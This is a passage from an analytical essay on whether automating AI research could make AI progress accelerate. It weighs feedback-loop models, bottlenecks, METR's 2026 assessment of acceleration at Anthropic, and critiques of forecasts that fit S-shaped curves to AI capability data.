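How far this can go depends on whether small experiments reveal which methods will work at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that an important method may look modest in a small test, and that some methods could make small models worse while improving large ones. Limits on compute would then hold back the discovery of such methods as well as their use. In the study's own experiments, however, the transformer's advantage was visible in models of a few million parameters and grew with scale. A researcher who compared how the two designs improved with size, and not just their scores at one size, could have seen its promise. But this is only one case, and small runs had misled the researchers behind the early scaling laws.

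Developers can also improve a model after pre-training, without another large pre-training run. The same paper cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But reasoning models need more compute to run, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can run fewer copies the longer each one reasons. Post-training therefore eases a shortage of training compute partly by increasing the compute needed to run models.

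The supply of chips need not stay fixed either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years.

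Several feedback loops can therefore sustain acceleration together even if each is too weak to do so alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the model, this happens if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. If software research contributed 0.7, growth on fixed compute would slow down. Another 0.4 from revenue that pays for chips and data would bring the total to 1.1, and growth would speed up. This second loop can run through one company's revenue as well as through the whole economy, so it could start before AI has much effect on national output.

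Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65%, and the production of more chips about 80%. These estimates, which are judgements based on qualitative arguments, make a permanent compute bottleneck look less likely. But chip production, the loop with the highest estimate, depends on building factories and data centres, which takes years. The estimates are therefore a better argument against the claim that growth must level off than for an explosion that compresses years of AI progress into months.

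### Research tasks that AI cannot do

Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In Jones (2025), the effect of AI on a research field similarly depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the tasks it doesn't perform hold back the rest. Thorstad's example, in which automating nine-tenths of a process makes it at most ten times faster, assumes the tasks come in fixed proportions.

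Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a more general formula. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited labour for them, and all L human researchers move to the rest, then

research output ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

The speed-up from automating research depends on both the share of tasks automated, α, and how well one task substitutes for another, σ. If α is 90%, output can rise tenfold when σ is 0 and about 370-fold when σ is 0.61, a value Tadepalli takes from an earlier model of AI automation.

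Like Ho and Whitfill, Tadepalli doubts that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, and therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. The return for efficiency is r, applied to the efficiency of running AI systems. The return for capability is the number of times the limit in the formula above doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

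An explosion on fixed compute requires the returns to both efficiency and capability to exceed 1, so the weaker return is the constraint. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI labour becomes abundant, but the pace of research is limited by how fast people finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves quickly, AI can work on more tasks, but the company has to spread the same compute over all of them and gains no extra artificial researchers.

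Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return from annual growth rates in natural logarithms, 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

The estimate for capability starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, an annual growth rate of 1.93. Software accounts for about 46% of that growth. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli infers that the share of work only humans can do shrinks by 1.31% for each 1% rise in the time horizon, so each doubling automates about 60% of what is left. The capability return is then

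(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5.

Both returns exceed 1, but the efficiency return is only slightly above it. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

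The result depends most on how fast efficiency grows. Both conditions held in 85% of the draws from the fastest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in none of those from the slowest fifth. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this growth rate. One, based on the falling price of running open models, is 1.17 a year and by itself would put the efficiency return at 1.36. Another, which counts only the gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that do not depend on scale, is 0.09 a year and by itself would put the return at about 0.1. The model's result could therefore reverse depending on whether better methods need more compute, which is disputed.

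The model also omits experimental compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so a compute shortage could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. It assumes that METR's tasks, which are mostly software, represent AI research, and that people will always do some of the work. An AI system that was better than any human at judging what to investigate would count only as more efficient, which could make the model too pessimistic.

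### Training time and data

Training runs take time even if research becomes almost instantaneous. Suppose a new generation of AI takes nine months of research and three months of training. If research becomes ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from twelve months to 3.9. Faster research alone can't shorten the cycle to less than three months, so new generations would arrive at most four times as often.

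A developer could train for less time, but on the same chips a one-month run provides only a third of the compute of a three-month run. Training methods would have to become three times as efficient to produce an equally capable model. With efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, that takes about seven months, though faster research would shorten the wait. Post-training and better tools can bring improvements between large runs, so three months is a minimum only for progress that needs a new pre-trained model.

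Data may limit some abilities much more than others. A program can check code or a mathematical proof within seconds, but the effects of a drug or a business decision may take years to appear. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect economic output. AI research needs only the narrow capabilities to become self-reinforcing.

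Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate without broad capabilities doing so, if each gain in efficiency improved them less than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in mathematics and software and slower progress elsewhere. They add that it could spread if a system that was good only at improving algorithms discovered how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help most in fields where data are scarce. A shortage of medical data, for example, wouldn't stop AI research from accelerating, but it could delay the effects on medicine.

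### Growth spurts

Progress may accelerate in one part of AI research but not in another. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which overall progress speeds up for a while and then slows to the pace of the part that AI has not improved.

Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and that AI improves only the second. Doubling the second process's efficiency cuts total compute to 75% of the original amount, a 33% gain in overall efficiency. The next doubling cuts it to 62.5%, a 20% gain, and the one after that to 56%, an 11% gain. Even if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total never falls below 50%. If the first process had used only 1% of the compute at the start, overall efficiency could have risen almost a hundredfold before levelling off.

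Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR which suggests that AI systems may exhaust the easy improvements quickly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. The returns to human labour, which cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general.

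Whether another spurt follows depends on whether AI can also improve the part that now limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. Yet *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured in logarithms, to one change of architecture, from LSTMs to transformers. If most future gains also come from new architectures, AI would be less help with the research that produces them.

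## Whether AI progress was accelerating in 2026

By 2026 AI companies had handed much of their everyday research to AI systems, so outsiders could start to check whether progress had become faster. Evidence of acceleration has to include a rise in the rate of improvement, since the existing trend already predicts steady improvement. It also has to rule out ordinary causes, above all faster growth in staff and chips. For example, if a company's chips began to grow tenfold a year instead of threefold, its capability scores should rise faster even without help from AI.

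Even an acceleration caused by AI might fade, as in the earlier example with r at 0.7. AI companies keep adding people and chips, so researchers have to calculate, rather than observe, whether the acceleration would continue with both held fixed.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale the index uses, which Epoch AI developed. At level 0 AI plays no part, and at level 3 it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4 AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works with no human involvement. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was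 at level 5.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of AI involvement. The figures are therefore self-reported, and Anthropic's own models did the grading.

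The percentages also don't measure how much time AI saves. Suppose they are shares of working time. If Claude finished the 26% instantly and saved no time elsewhere, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If it also halved the time for the other 64% or so in which it collaborates, research would go 2.4 times as fast. The same index is consistent with both outcomes, and with no speed-up at all if people spent the time they saved on checking Claude's work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

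In July 2026 OpenAI reported a different measure, the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding, which had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently finds the models useful, but much of that growth came from moving compute to a new use, and a share cannot keep growing at that rate for long. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, OpenAI's data also showed that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process and had not fully automated even some of the smaller tasks. Ramez Naam and Theo Jaffee have both stressed these limits.

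### How strong the feedback loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to get from the usefulness of AI to the shape of its growth. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1.

One extra ECI point makes AI systems more useful to researchers, which raises research effort, then efficiency, and finally ECI again. The loop sustains itself if each point leads to at least one more. Multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 ECI points, which is the earlier slope of ECI on compute in natural logarithms. The return to research, r, is estimated at about 1, so research effort has to rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research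 15% more productive.

The estimated return of 1 assumes that efficiency, staff and compute for experiments all grew steadily, tripling each year. It leaves out the compute that companies use to run AI researchers, for which there are almost no data. If total effort more than tripled each year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. The figure of 6.5 assumes that multiplying efficiency through better methods raises capability as much as multiplying training compute by the same factor, which may be false if many methods help mainly at large scale.

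The product of these two numbers is the number of ECI points a year that come from better methods (about 7 in their calibration) divided by the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of research effort (about 1.1). The best public ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If all 14 came from better methods, the threshold would fall to 8%. If only 4 did and the other 10 came from growing compute, it would rise to about 27%.

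There is very little evidence on the remaining quantity, the rise in research effort per ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points works out at

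ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9% a point.

The table applies the same calculation to other values. The last column assumes that people and chips keep growing as before. With a loop of strength 0.5, each point of progress then adds another half point, which adds a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, so progress ends up twice as fast as without the loop. In general, the loop multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − strength).

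| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Rise per point | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 1.6 times | 2.9% | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 4.3% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 8.7% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 15.5% | 1.01 | keeps rising |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It is self-reported, and technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2. It also covers only people's productivity, and research needs compute too. If labour has a third of the weight in research and compute two thirds, as in the OpenAI estimate of r, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold. The loop's strength is then about 0.19.

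They also expect the figure to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold at Anthropic between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. An average over 16 points can hide a trend like this. If the first eight points had each added 2% to research effort, the last eight would have had to add 15% each to reach a fourfold total, and the loop would already be at the threshold.

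### Naam's estimate

In September 2026, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he means strength in the same sense, his estimate is 0.1 to 0.2. This is lower than the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, but not unreasonable, since giving labour a third of the weight in the fourfold estimate produces a similar result. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

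He argues partly from diminishing returns, which imply that each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, believe that each ECI point now adds more to research than it used to. Both effects may be real, because ideas can get harder to find while AI becomes able to do more of the work. The calibration treats them separately, as the return to research and the rise in effort per ECI point.

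Naam also argued that progress showed no sign of accelerating. In September the public data mostly supported him, since the best ECI score was still rising in a straight line. The main exception was Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in the two months before that model, and discusses whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reviewed evidence including revenue, productivity and compute prices, and concluded that an acceleration driven by Anthropic might have begun but that it was too early to tell.

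A single jump in scores is hard to distinguish from a steeper trend until more models appear. If scores normally rise by 15 points a year and one model adds an extra 6, that year's gain is 1.4 times the usual one, even though every other model kept to the old pace. The next few models show whether the trend has changed. In late 2026, Anthropic had several of these that it had not released.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

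METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that overall progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

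The case for acceleration depends partly on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the released models alone could show a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. He argues that the unreleased models make this account untenable because they continue the steeper trend.

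The public ECI line could stay straight while Anthropic accelerated because it tracks the best released model from any company. One company can speed up for a time without bending that line, either by catching up with its rivals or by not releasing its best models. METR's finding therefore refutes the claim that no acceleration was visible anywhere, but it covers only Anthropic and the kinds of tasks benchmarks measure.

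METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. If Anthropic's earlier pace was close to the public line, 1.9 times that pace is about 27 ECI points a year. Steady growth in compute would still supply 7 to 10 of those points, so better methods would have to supply roughly 17 to 20, up from 4 to 7. Progress in methods would then have become three or four times as fast, while the total pace roughly doubled.

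METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. If Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, for example, it would still have reached 1.2 times its earlier level without AI's contribution.

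This attribution is much harder to check than the scores. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also reported no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to prevent further progress, but according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks too. Readers therefore cannot test METR's judgement on either point. It is still better evidence than Anthropic's own statements, because METR is independent of the company and had access that other outsiders lack.

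### What Anthropic says about its own pace

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, said that delegating AI development to AI was already speeding up the company's work. Anthropic's safety policy has a more exact test, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic will count progress as dramatically accelerated once its models are improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the change is plausibly due to AI and not to more compute or other inputs.

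Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, but its range extends well to either side, so the data do not show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

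Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he says that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Anthropic is about to sell shares, which gives it a reason to describe its progress as fast. But it also has a reason not to announce that it has crossed the threshold, because it plans to have taken specific steps by then to protect its models from theft and monitor its AI development. We therefore can't tell from its motives whether its figures are too high or too low.

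*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had warned that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's investigation went much deeper than those releases, but it also required Anthropic's invitation and gave Anthropic the right to redact.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A doubling of the pace is evidence for a stronger loop than Naam's. With a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, AI would eventually speed up progress by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.25, close to the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. If the loop caused the entire doubling, its strength would be about 0.5, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would imply 0.23 to 0.67. If AI caused only 80% of the change, the strength would be about 0.4.

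All these values are below 1, so AI could double the speed of progress, which would then settle at the new rate even though each improvement helps to produce the next. But the formula gives the pace that progress eventually reaches, and Anthropic's pace doubled within about a year. Either the feedback loop is stronger than 0.5, or the company got a one-time boost from handing so much of its research to AI at once. Such a boost is plausible because the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26%, and it cannot rise at the same rate for another year.

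The most recent self-reports suggest a stronger loop. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Mythos 5. If research effort really doubled between the two models, the loop passes the threshold as long as the newer model is less than 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. If labour has only a third of the weight, the gap must be less than 1.5 points.

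These reports are weak evidence for the same reasons the fourfold figure is. Anthropic's staff said they were 12 times as productive while its models were improving about twice as fast as before, so either the staff overestimated the gain or most of it did not make the models improve faster. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

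Noahpinion describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Progress could still accelerate further while revenue and investment grow fast enough to pay for the rising costs. But the speed-up of 2026 took place while spending was rising steeply, and it has not yet been tested without that growth in spending.

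## Why an unfinished curve does not reveal its ceiling

A distant ceiling has almost no effect on early growth. Some sceptics try to predict where AI progress will end by fitting an S-shaped curve to past measurements and reading off the level at which it flattens. This works badly while growth is still far below the ceiling.

Suppose three quantities start at 1 with a growth rate of 1. One grows exponentially, and the other two follow logistic curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000.

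| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 6 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 8 | 97 | 749 | 2,981 |

At time 2 the lowest value is only 6% below the highest, so an observer with 10% measurement error could not tell the curves apart. By time 8 the exponential is about 30 times as high as the lowest curve. The observer also has to estimate the growth rate from the same early data. An exponential with a growth rate of 0.97 reaches 6.96 at time 2, and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 reaches 6.95, so the observer could mistake the logistic curve for an exponential with a slightly lower growth rate.

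Measurements of AI are far less precise than this. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a main author of the time-horizon study, warns that many people overstate how precise the results are. *How to game the METR plot* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is more than four times the central estimate. With that much possible error, a single measurement on the lowest curve in the table would not rule out the exponential until the curve had passed three quarters of its ceiling.

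Corrections can also change the shape of the curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. This correction makes recent growth look slower, and the largest reduction is over three times the 6% gap at time 2.

### Forecasting the peak of an epidemic

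Epidemics are a useful comparison because researchers understand fairly well why they end. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, tried to forecast the peak of Spain's first COVID-19 wave from data collected before that peak. Their model divides the population into those who can catch the disease, those in confinement, those who are infected, and those who have recovered or died. They fitted it to active case counts up to 29 March, 18 days after schools closed, when growth had already begun to slow.

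The model matched the past data well, but the parameter values that fitted the data produced opposite forecasts. In 26% of the forecasts the lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak, and in the other 74% it only slowed the growth. Active cases peaked around 18 April, but this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, which may have helped bring about the peak. No curve fitted to the earlier data could have included that decision.

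The slowdown was no proof of an approaching peak either. In the model, the growth rate of cases falls during a lockdown from

β − m to βp/(p + q) − m,

where β is the infection rate, m is the rate at which infected people recover or die, q is the rate at which people enter confinement and p is the rate at which they leave it. With the median values from the fit (0.425, 0.021, 0.062 and 0.007 a day), cases double every 1.7 days at first and every 31 days later on. The curve bends sharply, yet cases keep growing until the disease starts to run out of people to infect. If p were 0.003 instead of 0.007, they would eventually start to fall.

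Castro and colleagues then checked whether better data would have helped. They used those median values to generate a series of observations without noise, and fitted the model to its growing phase. The forecasts still varied widely, and they gave a 3% chance that the lockdown would stop the epidemic, although in this artificial case it would not. Adding more data did not always narrow the range. AI forecasters have a harder task, because they have no agreed equation for progress and don't know what would run out.

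### A sigmoid fitted to 15 models

The best-known attempt to find a plateau in AI data is the one by Ge and colleagues. They took METR's time horizons for 15 models that were state of the art when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the steepness and timing of the curve. Only three of the 15 models, Grok-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, came out after the fitted inflection point of 6 June 2025, so the evidence that growth had begun to slow rested largely on them.

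The result depends heavily on how the fit weights errors. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared errors of the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits a straight line to their logarithms. Suppose a curve misses by 20% for both a model with a one-minute horizon and o3, whose horizon is 110 minutes. The errors are 0.2 and 22 minutes, so once squared, the error for o3 counts 12,100 times as much. In logarithms, the two errors count equally. The sigmoid therefore follows the newest models closely, while those from before 2024 have almost no effect on it. METR's method gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5, which suits a question about the whole period but makes a recent bend harder to detect.

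Ge and colleagues' second model has two parts, base skill, b, and reasoning, r:

h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r).

For models without reasoning training, r is zero. They tried three shapes for the growth of b and r over time and compared all the fits by their mean squared error on the horizons.

| Fitted curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
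| Two-part model, flexible curves | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues say that their comparison, which seems to strongly favour the single sigmoid, is neither rigorous nor fair. They scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and their models have more parameters than METR's. They also fitted the curves by different criteria, and chose only the single sigmoid to minimise the error in the table. A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best-fitting logistic curve can hardly fit worse than an exponential under the same criterion.

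The bottom row shows how much the criterion matters. With γ₂ close to zero, the two-part model with exponentials becomes METR's curve, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error was more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues had fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks. The table is therefore weak evidence about the shape of growth.

In the two-part model with sigmoids, base skill passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026, so progress levels off later than in the single-sigmoid model.

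Whether a curve has an inflection point also depends on the scale, and *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that charts of the time horizon and the ECI differ in little besides their scale. The logarithm of a logistic curve has no inflection point, because it rises more and more slowly from the start. A ceiling remains a ceiling on either scale, so a predicted ceiling is better to test than a predicted inflection point.

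### How the fit did on later models

Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling of their single sigmoid, but it must be twice the curve's value at its inflection point, which falls seven weeks after the release of o3. If the curve passes close to o3's 110 minutes, the ceiling is around 220 minutes.

METR later reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, the month the paper appeared. That is more than three times the estimated ceiling. For Claude Mythos Preview it reported at least 16 hours, more than four times the ceiling. The inflection date was also wrong, because growth per period was still increasing well after June 2025. The time horizon rose by about ten hours in the ten months between o3 and Opus 4.6, after rising by less than two hours in all the years before. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the version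 of the paper for the machine learning conference ICML, still repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed.

The comparison isn't exact, because METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026. For Opus 4.5, the new tasks raised the estimate only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, far too little to explain a threefold gap. Measurement error is a more serious concern, but if the interval for Opus 4.6 were proportionally as wide as the one for Opus 4.5, its lower end would be about four and a half hours, still above the estimated ceiling.

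The later models also exceeded the projections of METR's original exponential. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, a doubling time of seven months gives about five hours for February 2026, less than half of what METR reported for Opus 4.6. The two-part model's projections were also too low, since they nearly matched that exponential's until July 2026. Even people who expected rapid growth underestimated it. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January looked much too conservative within weeks.

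Progress could still level off after mid-2026, as the two-part model projects. METR's current tasks can hardly test this, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Time horizons measured on those tasks might seem to flatten near that level even if AI models kept improving. The best ECI score was still rising linearly in September 2026, but that was only three months after the projected inflection point for reasoning.

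### Stacked S-curves

The two-part model rests on an idea that both sides of the dispute use. Several technologies can each level off while the total keeps growing, provided that new ones take over in time. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about this for a total that is the product of k sigmoids, each with a ceiling of 1 and with inflection points spaced α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα).

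At first, each of the k factors grows exponentially at a rate of about 1, so the total grows at a rate of about k. The rate falls by about 1 each time a technology levels off. Growth continues until the last inflection point, and from then on the total is between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

If three technologies have inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate of the total is about 3 at the start, 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and 0.1 at time 14. Between times 6 and 10, the first technology improves by only 13%, but the total grows about 400-fold. A forecaster who watched only the first technology would correctly see it level off but be badly wrong about the total.

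Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the airspeed record rose as propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they neared their limits and a better technology replaced them. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because ramjets had reached their limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. An engineer who understood propellers could have predicted their limit correctly without knowing where the record would end.

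The theorem does not imply endless growth, however, because with a fixed number of technologies, growth slows at every step and then stops. So steady exponential growth requires new technologies to keep arriving. Ge and colleagues suggest that METR's trend amounts to a prediction that they will keep arriving, as they often have over the past decade.

### Modis's case against a singularity

Theodore Modis takes the argument from S-curves furthest. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that every real exponential is the early part of a logistic curve. When a logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential exceeds it by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling, the gap is 15%. Modis considers that too large to overlook, so by his reasoning a trend that still looks exponential must be at or below 13% of its ceiling.

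Modis bases a lower limit on what he calls common sense. He says growth below a tenth of its final size cannot seriously affect society, just as a seedling less than a tenth of the full-grown tree's height is vulnerable to rabbits. A trend that looks exponential and is starting to matter must then be between 10% and 13% of its ceiling. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), Modis concludes that such a trend can grow only 7 to 10 times further, and says he cannot think of one for which that much growth would be worrying.

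The lower limit is the weak point because it assumes that a technology's impact depends on its distance from the ceiling and not on what it can do. Computer chips are a counterexample. They had clearly changed business and science by 1990, yet if transistor counts kept doubling every two years, chips had tens of thousands of times as many transistors by 2022. Modis also expected Moore's law to bring less than an eightfold increase after 2012. Thorstad's transistor counts for 1972 and 2022 average one doubling every two years, which would be a 32-fold increase between 2012 and 2022 if the pace was steady.

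Modis's work on world population shows how much an estimated ceiling can depend on which years are fitted. Using data for 1900 to 2009, he finds a close fit to an S-curve that is already flattening. He puts the 1.2 billion people of 1850 at 8% of the ceiling, which implies a limit of about 15 billion. When he fits the population since the time of Christ, the ceiling is 1.75 trillion, to be reached by the year 2700. He gives this figure an uncertainty of up to 75% in either direction, at 90% confidence, but even the bottom of that range is about 440 billion. The stated error covers scatter around the chosen curve but does not cover the possibility that the curve is the wrong one. Modis reconciles the two results by suggesting that the present S-curve may be one step in a much larger one. If so, the close fit to the last century did not reveal the final ceiling.

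Modis's own research explains why early estimates are so poor. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), by Alain Debecker and Modis, reports some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one at 90% confidence. This is a respectable result, but it applies to a process known to be logistic and already half finished. A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't tell how much of the curve the data cover.

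Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis warns that fitting programs are generally biased in this direction, and that noisy data make the bias worse. To compensate, he usually makes several fits and keeps the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, ten years later, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low. Ge and colleagues describe no such correction, so this bias may help explain why later models passed the team's ceiling so soon.

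Modis has had successes too. He predicted from data up to 1988 that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all US deaths, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. It did level off at about that share by 1995. He was also right to distrust at least one exponential. The one he fitted to milestones in the history of the universe implied a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. Its failure doesn't confirm his logistic alternative, which puts the next milestone in 2033.

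He also has an answer to stacked S-curves. He argues that periods of slow growth separate the curves and last about as long as the periods of fast growth, and that a larger S-curve encloses the whole series. His examples include the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the Italian railways, built in three waves. Recent AI progress does not fit this pattern well. Ge and colleagues estimate that base skill passed its inflection point two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so the new technology arrived while the old one was still growing near its fastest rate. When curves overlap like this, there need not be a lull between them.

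### What "every exponential ends" leaves open

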